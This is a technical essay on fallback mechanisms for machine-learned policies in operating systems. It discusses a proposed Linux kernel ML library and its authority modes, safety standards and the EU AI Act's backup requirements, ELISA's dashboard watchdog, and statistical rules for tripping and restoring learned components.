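When a BPF scheduler fails, Linux removes it completely. *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) proposes a library that could instead reduce a model's authority in steps. Viacheslav Dubeyko, a kernel developer at IBM, presented it in February 2026 as an "initial vision" with four patches of prototype code. A model would send recommendations to one part of the kernel, such as a file system, and that part would follow all, some or none of them, depending on how well earlier ones had worked. The prototype defines these levels of authority but has no code for moving between them.

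### Why the model stays outside the kernel

Dubeyko chose to run the model in an ordinary process mainly because the kernel restricts floating-point arithmetic and a model running there could slow the machine. In a March 2026 paper on the library, Dubeyko adds that developers usually write models in Python, and that adapting a model to avoid floating-point arithmetic makes it less accurate. A process can also keep training the model as the workload changes.

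These reasons are weaker for small models. LinnOS runs its neural network inside the kernel in a few microseconds. Dubeyko's paper also cites LiteFlow, a 2022 system that runs a network in the kernel for quick decisions and tunes it with a slower process outside the kernel. In *Shouldn't this be in userspace?* (2026), a discussion among readers of the Linux news site LWN, one reader gave the example of an audio encoder whose network has fewer than 5,000 weights. It runs 50 times a second during a call and uses less than 0.02% of the processor.

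Keeping the model outside the kernel also protects the kernel from a crash in the model's code, although Dubeyko does not give this as a reason. However, the kernel then has to handle a process that may respond late, run out of memory or stop running.

### The proxy and its modes

Each part of the kernel that uses a model has a proxy, a piece of kernel code that deals with the model's process. The two communicate through special files, one for commands and another for data and recommendations. Dubeyko (2026), in *ml-lib*, describes the cycle:

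1. The process sends a start command and asks the proxy to prepare some data.
2. It reads the data and trains on it, then asks for more.
3. After enough training, it writes recommendations to the data file. These can be settings or even new code, such as a BPF program.
4. The kernel ignores, tests or applies the recommendations, depending on the current mode.
5. The proxy estimates whether they helped. If they made things worse, it reports the errors so that the process can correct the model.

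There are four modes:

| Mode | What the kernel does with recommendations |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Ignores them and runs the hand-written algorithm |
| Learning | Tries them for some operations and checks the results |
| Collaboration | Uses them for about half of operations |
| Recommendation | Lets them replace the hand-written algorithm |

A model moves from learning mode to collaboration mode as its predictions improve. It reaches recommendation mode when it is "mature enough" and does better than the hand-written algorithm. If its recommendations become inefficient, the proxy can return it to learning mode. Emergency mode is for a critical state. Dubeyko's examples are a very high load or "completely inadequate" recommendations.

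The proposal does not describe how a model leaves emergency mode or give a numerical threshold between inefficient advice, which leads to learning mode, and completely inadequate advice, which leads to emergency mode. It also defines collaboration mode in two slightly different ways. In the introduction to the patches, the model handles half of the operations, while Dubeyko's code comments describe good predictions that the default algorithm still has to correct. A default algorithm that corrects every recommendation gives much more protection than one that handles only half of the operations.

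### Cleaning a file system, mode by mode

Dubeyko's first planned use was in log-structured file systems, which write changed data to a new place instead of overwriting the old copy. The disk fills with segments that mix current and outdated blocks. To reclaim a segment, the file system copies its current blocks elsewhere and marks the whole segment as free, which Linux developers call garbage collection.

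The choice of segment determines how much the file system must copy and how much space it gains. Suppose a segment holds 512 blocks. If 150 are current, the file system copies 150 blocks and gains 362. If 450 are current, it copies 450 and gains only 62. A simple count can find the emptiest segment, so a model would have to add something else, such as predicting that programs are about to overwrite most of a segment's current blocks. Waiting would then avoid most of the copying.

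In Dubeyko's plan, the model receives the state of the segments and recommends which to clean and how many blocks to move at a time. A background task in the file system checks that each block is still current before moving it, so an outdated recommendation should waste effort but not damage data.

Suppose the hand-written rule picks segments with 150 current blocks on average, and a faulty model picks segments with 450. The cost of cleaning is

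cost = blocks copied / blocks gained

and it depends heavily on the model's share of the decisions. The 5% for learning mode is an invented figure, since Dubeyko specifies only "some operations".

| Mode | Model's share of decisions | Blocks copied per block gained |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0% | 0.41 |
| Learning | 5% | 0.48 |
| Collaboration | 50% | 1.42 |
| Recommendation | 100% | 7.26 |

The faulty model increases cleaning overhead by about 15% in learning mode, but multiplies it by more than 17 in recommendation mode. Starting in learning mode gives the proxy a chance to detect the fault before it gives the model more authority.

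If the model picked segments with 120 current blocks on average, its cost would be 0.31, and the proxy could promote it to collaboration mode and then to recommendation mode. If someone then installed a database that writes in a different pattern and the cost rose to 0.60, the proxy would send the model back to learning mode, where the hand-written rule makes most of the decisions while the model trains on the new pattern.

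That demotion might be a false trip. The hand-written rule chooses no segments in recommendation mode, so the proxy does not measure how the rule would have handled the database. The rule's cost might have risen to 0.80. Leaving a few percent of decisions to the rule at all times would provide a comparison, but the proposal does not include this.

Even collaboration mode, in which the model and the rule both select segments at the same time, does not compare them fairly. They select from the same segments, so if the model takes the emptiest ones, the rule is left with fuller ones and looks worse than it is.

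Other kernel decisions produce even less measurable feedback. When memory runs out, Linux kills a program to free some. The LWN reader anton (2026), in *My calendar must be wrong*, could not see where a model would get enough feedback to learn which program to kill. For scheduling, anton thought feedback was possible but would probably have to account for what matters for each thread.

### When the disk is nearly full

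Cleaning normally happens in the background, where a late recommendation does no harm. Jan Kara warned that the kernel and the model could end up waiting for each other when programs write faster than the file system can clean and new writes have to wait for free segments. Dubeyko first replied that the kernel would share data, receive recommendations, and control how and when they were applied, without requesting any action from the process.

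Kara then explained how cleaning could still get stuck. Writing data to disk needs a free segment, and freeing one may need the model's decision, so neither can proceed if the model's process is itself waiting for a disk write. The process could end up waiting just by changing data in a memory-mapped file, because Linux makes programs wait when too much changed data has built up. Kara had seen such deadlocks in practice.

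Dubeyko answered that cleaning usually runs in the background, separately from ordinary writes. Kara called that "the easy case". Under heavy write pressure, the file system would need a fallback inside the kernel and logic to trigger it, which Kara expected to become "kind of hairy".

Emergency mode looks like the fallback that Kara wanted, though neither of them mentioned it in this exchange. It would work only if the file system entered it early enough, because cleaning needs free space to copy blocks into. If programs fill 10 segments a second and the switch takes 2 seconds, the file system must start switching while at least 20 free segments remain, plus whatever the hand-written rule needs to start cleaning. The code that decides when to switch must also run entirely in the kernel, without waiting for the model.

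### What the posted code does

The library's standard functions sensibly start a new model in emergency mode, so the kernel ignores it until something promotes it to another mode, but nothing in the four patches does this. If a kernel developer replaces the standard functions and leaves out the one that creates a model, the model starts in an "unknown" mode, for which Dubeyko defines no behaviour.

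The library has functions meant to judge the state of the system, apply a recommendation, measure its efficiency and correct the mode, but for now each one returns a "not supported" error. Even if a file system supplies its own versions, the library's functions return the error without calling them. The code therefore does not specify who declares a critical state, how the proxy measures efficiency, or what thresholds it uses.

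An administrator could not intervene either. The command file accepts four commands: start, stop, prepare a dataset and discard a dataset. None of them sets the mode, and no file shows it. The start and stop commands only change a status label and log a reminder that someone still has to write the real functions. A request for new data changes the label back to "running", even after a stop command.

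The patches also don't protect against a failed process or proxy. If the process died in recommendation mode, its recommendations would stop arriving, and cleaning could stop too unless the proxy detected the failure. SOL handles this with an expiry time on each prediction, but Dubeyko's data structure for a recommendation is still empty, so it has no field for one. The library stores the mode as a single number, which would not change if the proxy itself hung, and the file system might keep relying on the model indefinitely. A separate watchdog, which the proposal lacks, could check the age of the proxy's last assessment and force emergency mode if it was too old.

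Only a test driver uses the library. When a program requests data, the driver fills a 1,024-byte buffer with copies of one random byte. A program can write recommendations to a second buffer, but the driver never applies them. The sample output in the instructions shows a test program reading back the message it has just written. The posted driver could not produce that output, because it reads from one buffer and writes to the other.

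### How kernel developers responded

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied within hours that he had found no documentation for the library and that it was "perhaps more important" to see a real user of it. Dubeyko agreed that documentation was necessary but wanted to test the design on a real use first. The two planned uses were file-system cleaning and an extension of DAMON, the part of Linux that monitors how programs use memory.

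Barry Song asked for measured gains over hand-written algorithms and received a similar answer. Dubeyko offered no measurements and described the patches as a first step towards agreeing on an interface. Song then asked for a prototype that covered the whole path from the model to the kernel, ideally for file-system cleaning. Dubeyko pointed to the existing early-stage code and promised to extend it.

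Others questioned whether Linux needed a new library. Chris Mason, who had read the description but not the code, thought it was "reinventing BPF", which already lets programs observe the kernel, communicate with it and override some of its decisions. Mason had also recommended BPF to Dubeyko at the Linux Plumbers Conference. Dubeyko's slides for a discussion there, *ML applications in Linux kernel BoF* (2025), had called machine learning in the kernel an "inevitable step". Mason also argued that using BPF would attract collaborators faster, and that a working result would make larger kernel changes easier to justify. Kara saw the library as one more way for the kernel to call an outside program, and asked why the existing ways were not enough.

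On LWN, RazeLighter777 made the same objection and pointed out that no real part of the kernel supplied data to the library. The reader also complained about the lack of tests, and someone replied that the code "doesn't do anything yet", so there was nothing to test. Some readers liked the general idea. One suggested using machine learning to set processor speeds, because Linux's default method depends on many manually chosen values. Another saw plenty of uses for AI in Linux but thought BPF and an ordinary process could handle nearly all of them.

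The objection about existing interfaces is strong for carrying data and recommendations, which BPF can already do. AKTS, for example, lets a model change a scheduler's policy by writing one number. The objection is weaker for the four modes, because BPF has no standard way to give a model more or less authority according to its results. A shared library could save each kernel developer from inventing their own, but Dubeyko has not yet written that part.

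Dubeyko took the criticism well and told Kara that the next step would produce "something real or I will fail". Kara accepted that answer. SeongJae Park, a DAMON developer, offered to help with the memory-monitoring work, and Dubeyko said that implementation would begin.

### After February

The March paper describes the same four modes and lists both planned uses as future work. It reports no experiments, so it would not have met the conditions Mason had set for discussing the library at the 2026 Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory Management and BPF Summit.

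The summit's BPF sessions began on 4 May, according to bpfconf. There appears to be no public account of a session on Dubeyko's library, and no second version of the patches seems to have followed.

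## What safety standards and the EU AI Act ask of a backup

No rule requires Linux developers to give a scheduler or a file-system library a working fallback. But when an operating system helps control a car, an aircraft or a medical device, a failure can injure someone, and the manufacturer usually has to show that the product is safe before selling it. Standards describe accepted ways of doing this. Following them is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, while laws such as the EU's AI Act bind everyone they cover.

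### Backups in the functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers three cases, including the use of a conventional safety function to guard equipment controlled by AI.

TR 5469 takes its definition of a safety function from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A developer applying this definition to a fallback has to name both the hazardous event and the safe state. "Return to the default scheduler" would not be enough until someone had shown that the equipment is safe under that scheduler.

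Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarised the designs in a late draft of TR 5469:

- A non-AI backup takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may perform worse than the AI component, and it can be a "fail-safe null action", meaning that it does nothing.
- A supervisor restricts the AI component to a set of safe actions.
- If neither a backup nor safe limits are available, several AI components run side by side and a voter combines their outputs.

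Linux's replacement of a failed BPF scheduler resembles the first design, and Bilal and colleagues' packet filter resembles the second.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The rules on independence come from older standards such as IEC 61508. Under that standard, if safety functions share software with other functions, all of that software counts as safety-related unless the design prevents failures in the other functions from disturbing the safety functions. A heuristic in the same kernel as a learned policy would be hard to justify under this rule, because the manufacturer would have to prove the separation or develop the whole kernel, including the model, to the safety standard.

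A successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the guidance will again cover conventional functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of the examples in April 2026, and there appears to be no published edition yet. Even the part titled "Requirements" will bind only those who adopt it or whose regulator or customer requires it.

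### Cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, is the main document on AI safety in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must argue, with evidence, that the AI component's remaining risk is acceptable. A conventional monitor or backup can support that argument, but the specification does not require every AI component to have one.

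ISO 26262 determines how independent the monitor must be. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Ordinary software is graded QM, for "quality managed". Designers can assign a safety requirement to a monitor and leave the complex software at QM, but only if they show that the complex software cannot interfere with the monitor.

For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, which, like the Simplex architecture, guards a complex function with a monitor, a switch and a simpler recovery function. These safeguards need the level of assurance that the hazard requires, and a fault in the complex function must not be able to disable them. The recovery function is essential because most aircraft cannot respond to a fault by stopping. ASTM published the practice for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. It is voluntary, but an aviation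 authority can accept it as one way to meet its rules.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires their designers to make effective human oversight possible. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

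Nobody can review a scheduler's decisions one by one, so the stop procedure matters most for an AI component in a kernel. The SysRq-S key, which removes a BPF scheduler, is one such procedure. Whether the resulting state is safe depends on the product. In a drug-delivery device, the conventional scheduler might keep the dose on time, or the device might have to stop and sound an alarm.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include "backup or fail-safe plans". Because redundancy is optional, a manufacturer could satisfy Article 15 by other means. The article also does not require a backup to be free of AI or specify how separate it must be from the system it backs up.

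### Which operating-system components the articles cover

An AI component is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a product (or is itself the product), the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience no longer qualifies. But a component qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its other purpose.

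Most learned kernel policies exist to improve performance, but those that can also affect safety matter more. For example, the manufacturer of a hospital infusion pump may describe its learned scheduler as a way to save power, but if the scheduler can delay the program that controls the dose, its failure could hurt a patient.

Articles 14 and 15 apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. They do not apply directly to products in Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery, so the EU is writing corresponding requirements into each industry's own legislation. A separate list, Annex III, covers uses such as safety components in critical digital infrastructure.

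| AI component | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Learned scheduler on an ordinary cloud server | Normally no |
| Model that reads ahead in an infusion pump's old log files | Probably not, if a failure only delays a report |
| Learned scheduler that can delay the pump's dosing program | Probably yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI that controls fire alarms in a critical data centre | Probably yes, from 2 December 2027 |
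| Learned scheduler in a car's dashboard computer | Not directly |
| Learned scheduler in an aircraft | Not directly, but new aviation rules must take them into account |
| Learned safety component in a factory machine | Not directly, but machinery rules must reflect them by 2 August 2028 |

With an independent backup, the pump's learned scheduler might not be a safety component. If a separate chip controlled the dose and the scheduler only updated the screen, a scheduling failure might endanger nobody. The amended definition does not specify whether to judge a failure with or without the backup in place.

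The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, which describes a neural network that chooses tasks. In MorphSched, a language model writes the scheduler, which then runs as fixed code, so the scheduler may fall outside the definition even if it behaves as unpredictably as a neural network.

The duties fall mainly on the company that sells the product. A supplier of AI components must normally agree in writing to give that company the information it needs, but the Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A pump maker that used a learned policy from the public Linux kernel would therefore have to gather much of the evidence itself.

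### The postponed dates

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

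The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15, but they may still apply less widely. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing laws for Section A products give equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. Those limits could cover medical devices. A pump model that is on the market before the requirements take effect can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Adding a learned scheduler to the part that controls the dose might well count as a significant change.

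### Linux and the dashboard warning light

The ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) has worked through the design of a backup for Linux in a car. Its example is the dashboard warning lights, or telltales, which software now draws on a screen in many cars. *Automotive WG Update* (Ahmann, 2022) explains that the project chose telltales because they involve few components and typically need only ASIL A or B. The example contains no AI, but the watchdog is designed on the assumption that Linux may fail for any reason, which would include a bad learned policy.

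Albertella (2023), in *Telltale Safety Analysis*, takes a "check engine" light as the first case and names the main parts. The design works roughly as follows:

1. The dashboard manager, a program running on Linux, receives the warning and has the light drawn on the screen.
2. A second program, the checking control, reads the drawn image back from memory and compares it with the image that should be there.
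3. The safety manager responds if the two differ.
4. A watchdog outside Linux checks that the safety software is still working, and puts the dashboard into its safe state if it is not.

The watchdog uses challenge and response, which *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux* (Ahmann and Albertella, 2025) traces to the standard monitoring concept for engine controllers. It sends a question, such as a number, and the software must return the correct answer within a set time. This is a stricter test than waiting for a ping, as an ordinary watchdog timer does, because a program stuck in a loop might keep sending pings but is unlikely to keep calculating correct answers.

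In *Decoding Safe(ty) Linux Architectural Approaches for Critical Systems*, Ahmann (2025) gives the safe state for each of three common Linux designs as a shutdown or restart, which does not include a working warning light. Ahmann considers it practically impossible today for Linux to keep operating through a failure. For a dashboard, a shutdown would presumably mean a blank screen. The driver would lose the speedometer as well as the warning light, but could see that something is wrong. If only the warning light failed, the dashboard would look the same as when the engine is healthy.

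*SafetyGuard* (Duraisamy, 2026), which describes a software watchdog, leaves the choice of safe state to each application's developers. A blank screen is acceptable in a dashboard but could hide an emergency on a patient monitor. Ahmann suggests keeping an application working after a failure by running it on three systems and comparing their results. If one system goes wrong, the other two can continue, perhaps with reduced service.

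### What the outside watchdog catches

ELISA does not appear to have published a list of the faults that its watchdog would catch, but the design implies the following:

| Fault | Does the outside watchdog respond? |
|---|---|
| Linux crashes or hangs | Yes, because the answers stop |
| A scheduler starves the safety manager | Yes, because the answers are late |
| Linux draws the wrong light and the checking control detects it | Yes, if the safety manager then withholds its answers |
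| The checking control accepts a wrong image | No |
| The dashboard manager misses the engine fault | No, because the drawn and expected images match |
| The screen fails after the point where the software reads the image back | No |

Albertella notes that the dashboard manager may itself need to meet safety requirements, because it supplies the data for the check. The GitHub user reiterative (2023) submitted a description of the analysis for review, and a colleague proposed waiting until a later round to consider whether the display actually shows the light.

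The watchdog can also miss a check that runs too rarely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the checking control runs every 100 milliseconds, the watchdog acts after 200 milliseconds without a correct answer, and blanking the screen takes 50:

longest time a wrong light stays on screen = 100 + 200 + 50 = 350 milliseconds

That might be acceptable, since Ahmann points out that drivers react more slowly than displays. But if a learned scheduler favours the navigation map and lets the checking control run only every 2 seconds, the wrong light can stay for 2.25 seconds. The watchdog detects nothing unusual because the safety manager still answers every question on time. To prevent this, the safety manager could calculate each answer from a value that only a recently completed check can supply. A late check would then produce a wrong answer or none.

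Android's *Display Safety* describes a design in which an Android program draws most of the dashboard, a separate "high availability renderer" draws the safety-related parts, such as warning lights, and a safety monitor checks that those parts match the state of the vehicle. If the renderer is independent of Android, the warning lights can keep working when Android crashes, so the design provides a backup for them as well as a way to detect failure.

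ELISA's example is a teaching aid. *We invite you to get your hands dirty* (Ahmann, 2021) ruled out turning it into a fully qualified product, and *Elements towards functional safety use cases with Linux in Automotive* (Ahmann, 2022) warns that the project cannot relieve companies of their legal obligations. ELISA's plans in February 2026, listed in *Systems and Automotive WG* (Ahmann, 2026), included moving the telltale monitoring to Zephyr, a small real-time operating system separate from Linux. The same list includes the entry "AI in safety systems?", with no further detail.

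## Who triggers the fallback and who ends it

ELISA's dashboard depends on a watchdog outside Linux, but most of the other designs leave the decision to software on the same machine. Some AI components contain their own checks, while others rely on a separate monitor, a hardware circuit or a person. The designs also differ in how fast the fallback starts and in what brings the AI component back:

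| Case | Trigger | Response time | Return of the AI component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware watchdog timer | Pings stop | 60 seconds in the kernel's example | With the reboot |
| Simplex pendulum | State leaves the recoverable region, or a command is late | Checks every 2 milliseconds | Automatic, well inside the region |
| Load balancer | A queue exceeds 100 requests | Next request | Automatic, once the safety condition is met again |
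| SOL's SmartOverclock | Late prediction, poor model or idle processor | 5 seconds for a late prediction, up to about 90 for an idle processor | Automatic, when the check passes |
| LinnOS guardrail | More than 5% false submits | Checks every second | No rule |
| sched_ext | Stalled task, error, lockup or key press | Up to 45 seconds for a stall, by default | When a person or program loads the scheduler again |
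| SchedCP | Drop in performance | Not stated | Not stated |
| AKTS | Invalid policy number | Same decision | Next valid number |
| Linux machine-learning library | Poor recommendations or a critical state | Not stated | In steps, but only planned |

### Checks inside and outside the component

Checks inside an AI component can use information that is hard to get elsewhere, such as the readings its model is about to learn from. But these checks can fail when the component does. If a SOL agent crashes, its checks stop too, so operators need a way to clean up after it from outside the agent. A model's answers may also give no sign that it is wrong. The small language models that Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh tested chose the same scheduling policy whether the machine was busy or quiet.

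A separate software monitor can keep working after the model crashes if it still gets processor time and fresh measurements. sched_ext's stall watchdog uses the kernel's own record of when each task became ready, so it doesn't depend on the BPF scheduler for data. The LinnOS guardrail is less independent because LinnOS itself supplies the error rate.

Hardware depends on even less software. A timer circuit keeps counting when the whole kernel hangs, but it detects only silence.

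A person can respond to a problem that no rule covers, such as a machine that has become sluggish for no obvious reason. But people take seconds or minutes to react, and nobody watches most servers continuously. A manual control such as SysRq-S is therefore a useful addition to automatic triggers, but it could not replace the trigger that catches a falling pendulum.

### Early signals and late signals

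A monitor can detect an unusual input before the model acts on it. It can measure prediction error only once the true outcome is known, and harm to the workload only after bad decisions have added up. A missed deadline is the easiest signal to detect, since it takes one comparison with a clock, but deadline checks don't catch bad decisions made on time.

Early signals predict harm less reliably because an unusual input may still lead to a good prediction, and a bad prediction may do no damage. For example, SmartOverclock's broken model did no damage with a program that always benefited from a higher speed. A monitor that reacts to every unusual input will often trigger the fallback unnecessarily, while one that waits for harm lets some of it happen.

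According to Wang and colleagues, Azure's existing watchdogs check for simple conditions that very probably indicate a problem, so they often detect a problem only once it is already affecting customers. The researchers call SOL's own check on results a "lagging indicator" for the same reason. The original SmartHarvest relied on that kind of check alone, so the researchers added one that tests the model's accuracy. When they gave the agent a model that consistently underestimated demand, the added check reduced the effect on customers' response times by a factor of up to four.

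Late signals are uncertain in a different way, because they show that something is wrong but not what caused it. Response times may rise because of the model, a failing disk or a rush of customers. If the model is not the cause, turning it off is a false trip, even though the harm is real.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, Gohil, Dev and colleagues from Google and MIT measured how badly models can fail on out-of-distribution inputs. They trained six kinds of model to predict how much memory bandwidth a mix of programs would use on a given type of server. A scheduler could use the prediction to avoid overloading a machine. Their data contained 1.2 million examples from four types of server in Google's data centres.

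On new examples from the same four server types, the models' average errors ranged from 6.6% to 8.5%. On a fifth type, code-named Amber, they ranged from 56% to 94%. The neural network had the highest error on Amber, although its error on the first four types was only 7.0%.

Gohil and colleagues wanted the scheduler to ignore such predictions and use a heuristic. It can't check a prediction against the true answer in advance, so they used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights instead of a single value. Every run draws new weights from those ranges and gives a slightly different answer. They ran the network 100 times on each input and used the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) as a measure of uncertainty, in gigabytes per second:

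| Servers used for training | Servers used for testing | Average error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | The same four | 8.7% | 1.2 |
| Quartz, Jade, Topaz, Opal | Amber | 47.7% | 15.6 |
| Quartz, Topaz | The same two | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Jade | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

Jade and Opal were new to the network in the second experiment, but their data resembled its training data and its predictions remained usable. A rule that turned the model off on every new type of server would have done so unnecessarily on both. An uncertainty limit of, say, 8 would have rejected only Amber. However, the reported uncertainties are averages, so they do not show how many individual predictions would fall on the wrong side of the limit.

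Gohil and colleagues let an expert who knows how much error is acceptable for the task choose the limit. Their method took 600 milliseconds to process a batch of 512 inputs on a powerful graphics processor, or more than a millisecond each, while LinnOS makes a whole prediction in 4 to 6 microseconds. They consider the method suitable for dividing up a server's resources every few seconds, but not for microsecond scheduling. Measuring an input's distance from the training data takes much less computation, but a sensible distance limit is hard to choose when the inputs have many dimensions.

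Newer results are mixed. In Bogdan's 2026 tests on a disk model, nine methods for spotting unreliable predictions did about as well as guessing. This is compatible with Amber's finding, because Amber's data was unlike the training data, whereas the disk model had a bias that made it wrong about familiar inputs too.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a way to choose the limit for a robot. The method first fixes the largest perception error that the robot's controller can tolerate, then calibrates the detector to start the fallback when the error exceeds it. This guarantees with high probability that the robot stays within its limits. The method suits developers who can run a few trials in a new setting before deployment. Google could do something similar with a few servers of a new type if it measured their true bandwidth use during the trials.

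*SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, replaces an action with one from a fallback policy if the action looks too risky or has too little support in the training data. It sets both limits using held-out data. The fallback policy is itself learned, so SEVI does not return to conventional control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes robots that use a large language model to select the fallback, which would be far too slow for most kernel decisions.

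### How often a 5% limit is wrong

The LinnOS guardrail trips if more than 5% of predictions are false submits. Even with an accurate count, such a limit will sometimes give the wrong result, because a short run of requests can contain unusually many or few errors by chance.

Suppose that a model's true error rate is an acceptable 3%, that each error is independent of the others, and that the kernel checks a window of the latest n requests. The number of errors X then follows the binomial distribution:

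chance of a false trip = P(X > 0.05n), with X ~ Binomial(n, 0.03)

In a window of 100 requests, the model makes three errors on average, and six are enough to trip the guardrail. This happens in about 8% of checks. If the true error rate is 10%, the guardrail should trip, but about 6% of windows contain five errors or fewer. Longer windows reduce both kinds of mistake:

| Window | False trips (true rate 3%) | Missed trips (true rate 10%) | Time to fill at 100 requests a second | Average time to a false trip |
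|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 8.1% of checks | 5.8% of checks | 1 second | 12 seconds |
| 300 requests | 2.0% | 0.1% | 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 requests | 0.02% | Almost none | 10 seconds | 12 hours |

The last column assumes that every check uses new requests. With 100 requests a second and a check every second, the guardrail would turn off a good model after 12 seconds on average.

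Missed trips do not build up in this way. A bad model has only a 6% chance of passing one check and a 0.3% chance of passing two in a row, so a miss usually delays the switch by one second. Requiring more evidence before switching therefore makes sense. If the guardrail tripped only after two failed checks in a row, the average time to a false trip would rise from 12 seconds to nearly 3 minutes, and the guardrail would respond to a bad model about one second later.

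A longer window means a longer delay. On a quiet disk with 36 reads a second, 1,000 reads take 28 seconds to arrive. The kernel could instead check the most recent 1,000 requests every second. If the error rate jumped from 3% to 10%, the average over those requests would pass 5% after about 290 new ones, or 3 seconds at 100 requests a second. With a window of 100 requests, that would take about 30 new ones.

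Real errors often cluster. When a disk starts internal housekeeping, for example, it can delay several reads in a row. Suppose predictions are right or wrong in blocks of five, with the same 3% overall error rate. The false-trip rate rises from 8% to 12% for 100 requests, but from 0.02% to 4% for 1,000 requests, because those 1,000 requests now provide only 200 independent observations.

A designer therefore needs records from real workloads to choose the window. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* also recommends using historical data to set limits, and warns that false alarms can do more harm than the faults the alarms are meant to prevent.

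### Rules for return

The simplest rule is to restore the AI component automatically when the condition that stopped it clears. This works well for temporary problems such as a late prediction, but it requires a measurement that remains valid during the fallback. SOL's model keeps making predictions during that time, and *SEVI*'s learned policy keeps proposing actions, so both systems can assess the unused outputs.

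The load balancer that Mao and colleagues built has a weaker basis for returning control to the model. Shorter queues show that the fallback has reduced the backlog, but not that the model has improved. The model may fill the queues again, and the design relies on it learning from the penalty over several such episodes.

A trial period tests the component on a little real work first, as a half-open circuit breaker does. The learning mode in Dubeyko's proposal would serve a similar purpose. Circuit breakers commonly require a set number of successes in a row, but this rule works badly for models because even a good one makes mistakes. A model with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance of getting ten predictions right in a row. Requiring 50 in a row cuts that to 0.5%, but a good model with a 3% error rate would then pass only 22% of the time. Measuring the error rate over a longer trial distinguishes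 these two models much better, though it may be slow. If the model handles 5% of 100 requests a second, collecting 1,000 results takes 200 seconds.

The strictest rule leaves the component off until a person restores it. This suits a programming error, which will probably cause the same failure again. But it creates a lot of manual work when false trips are common. If each server had one false trip every 12 hours, a company with 1,000 servers would have to restore models by hand about 2,000 times a day.

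sched_ext comes close to this rule, but the kernel does not require a person to reload the scheduler. If an administrator has set up a service that restarts failed programs, that service could load the same faulty scheduler again within seconds. A compromise is to allow a few automatic returns and then, after perhaps three trips in an hour, wait for a person.

### Switching back and forth

Automatic return can make a system alternate rapidly between the AI component and the fallback. For example, if a model's true error rate is exactly 5% and the system uses a window of 1,000 requests with a single limit of 5%, chance alone puts the measured rate above the limit in nearly half of all windows. The system would switch every few windows although nothing had changed.

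Setting separate limits for turning the model off and restoring it, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents most of this. Suppose the kernel turns the model off when its measured error rate rises above 5% and restores it only when the rate falls below 3%. While the model is off, the kernel measures the rate from predictions that it records but does not act on. The model with the 5% error rate would still be turned off quickly, but fewer than one window in a thousand would have a rate low enough to restore it. If its true rate later fell to 2%, the kernel would restore it almost at once.

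The pendulum experiment used such a gap to stop its two controllers from alternating. A wider gap reduces switching but keeps a recovered model off for longer. A minimum time in each state, or a wait that doubles after every trip, also slows the alternation.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) presents AutoSafe, which combines the learned action with the safe one to avoid the abrupt switch of a Simplex design. This is possible when an action is a number, such as a motor's force or a processor's speed, but not when a scheduler must choose which task to run.

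### Deliberate triggering

A hostile program may want the fallback to start, either to slow down other programs or because the heuristic gives it a larger share of the machine. If all programs share one error count, it can do this with a small part of the traffic. Suppose the model is wrong about 3% of ordinary requests, and the hostile program sends requests so erratic that the model is wrong about half of them. To push the overall rate past 5%, the program must send

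share of requests = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.50 − 0.03) = 4.3%

The kernel could count errors for each program separately and turn the model off only for the program responsible, but each count would then grow slowly. A program making four requests a second would take 25 seconds to fill a window of 100 requests, and even a window of that size gives many false trips.

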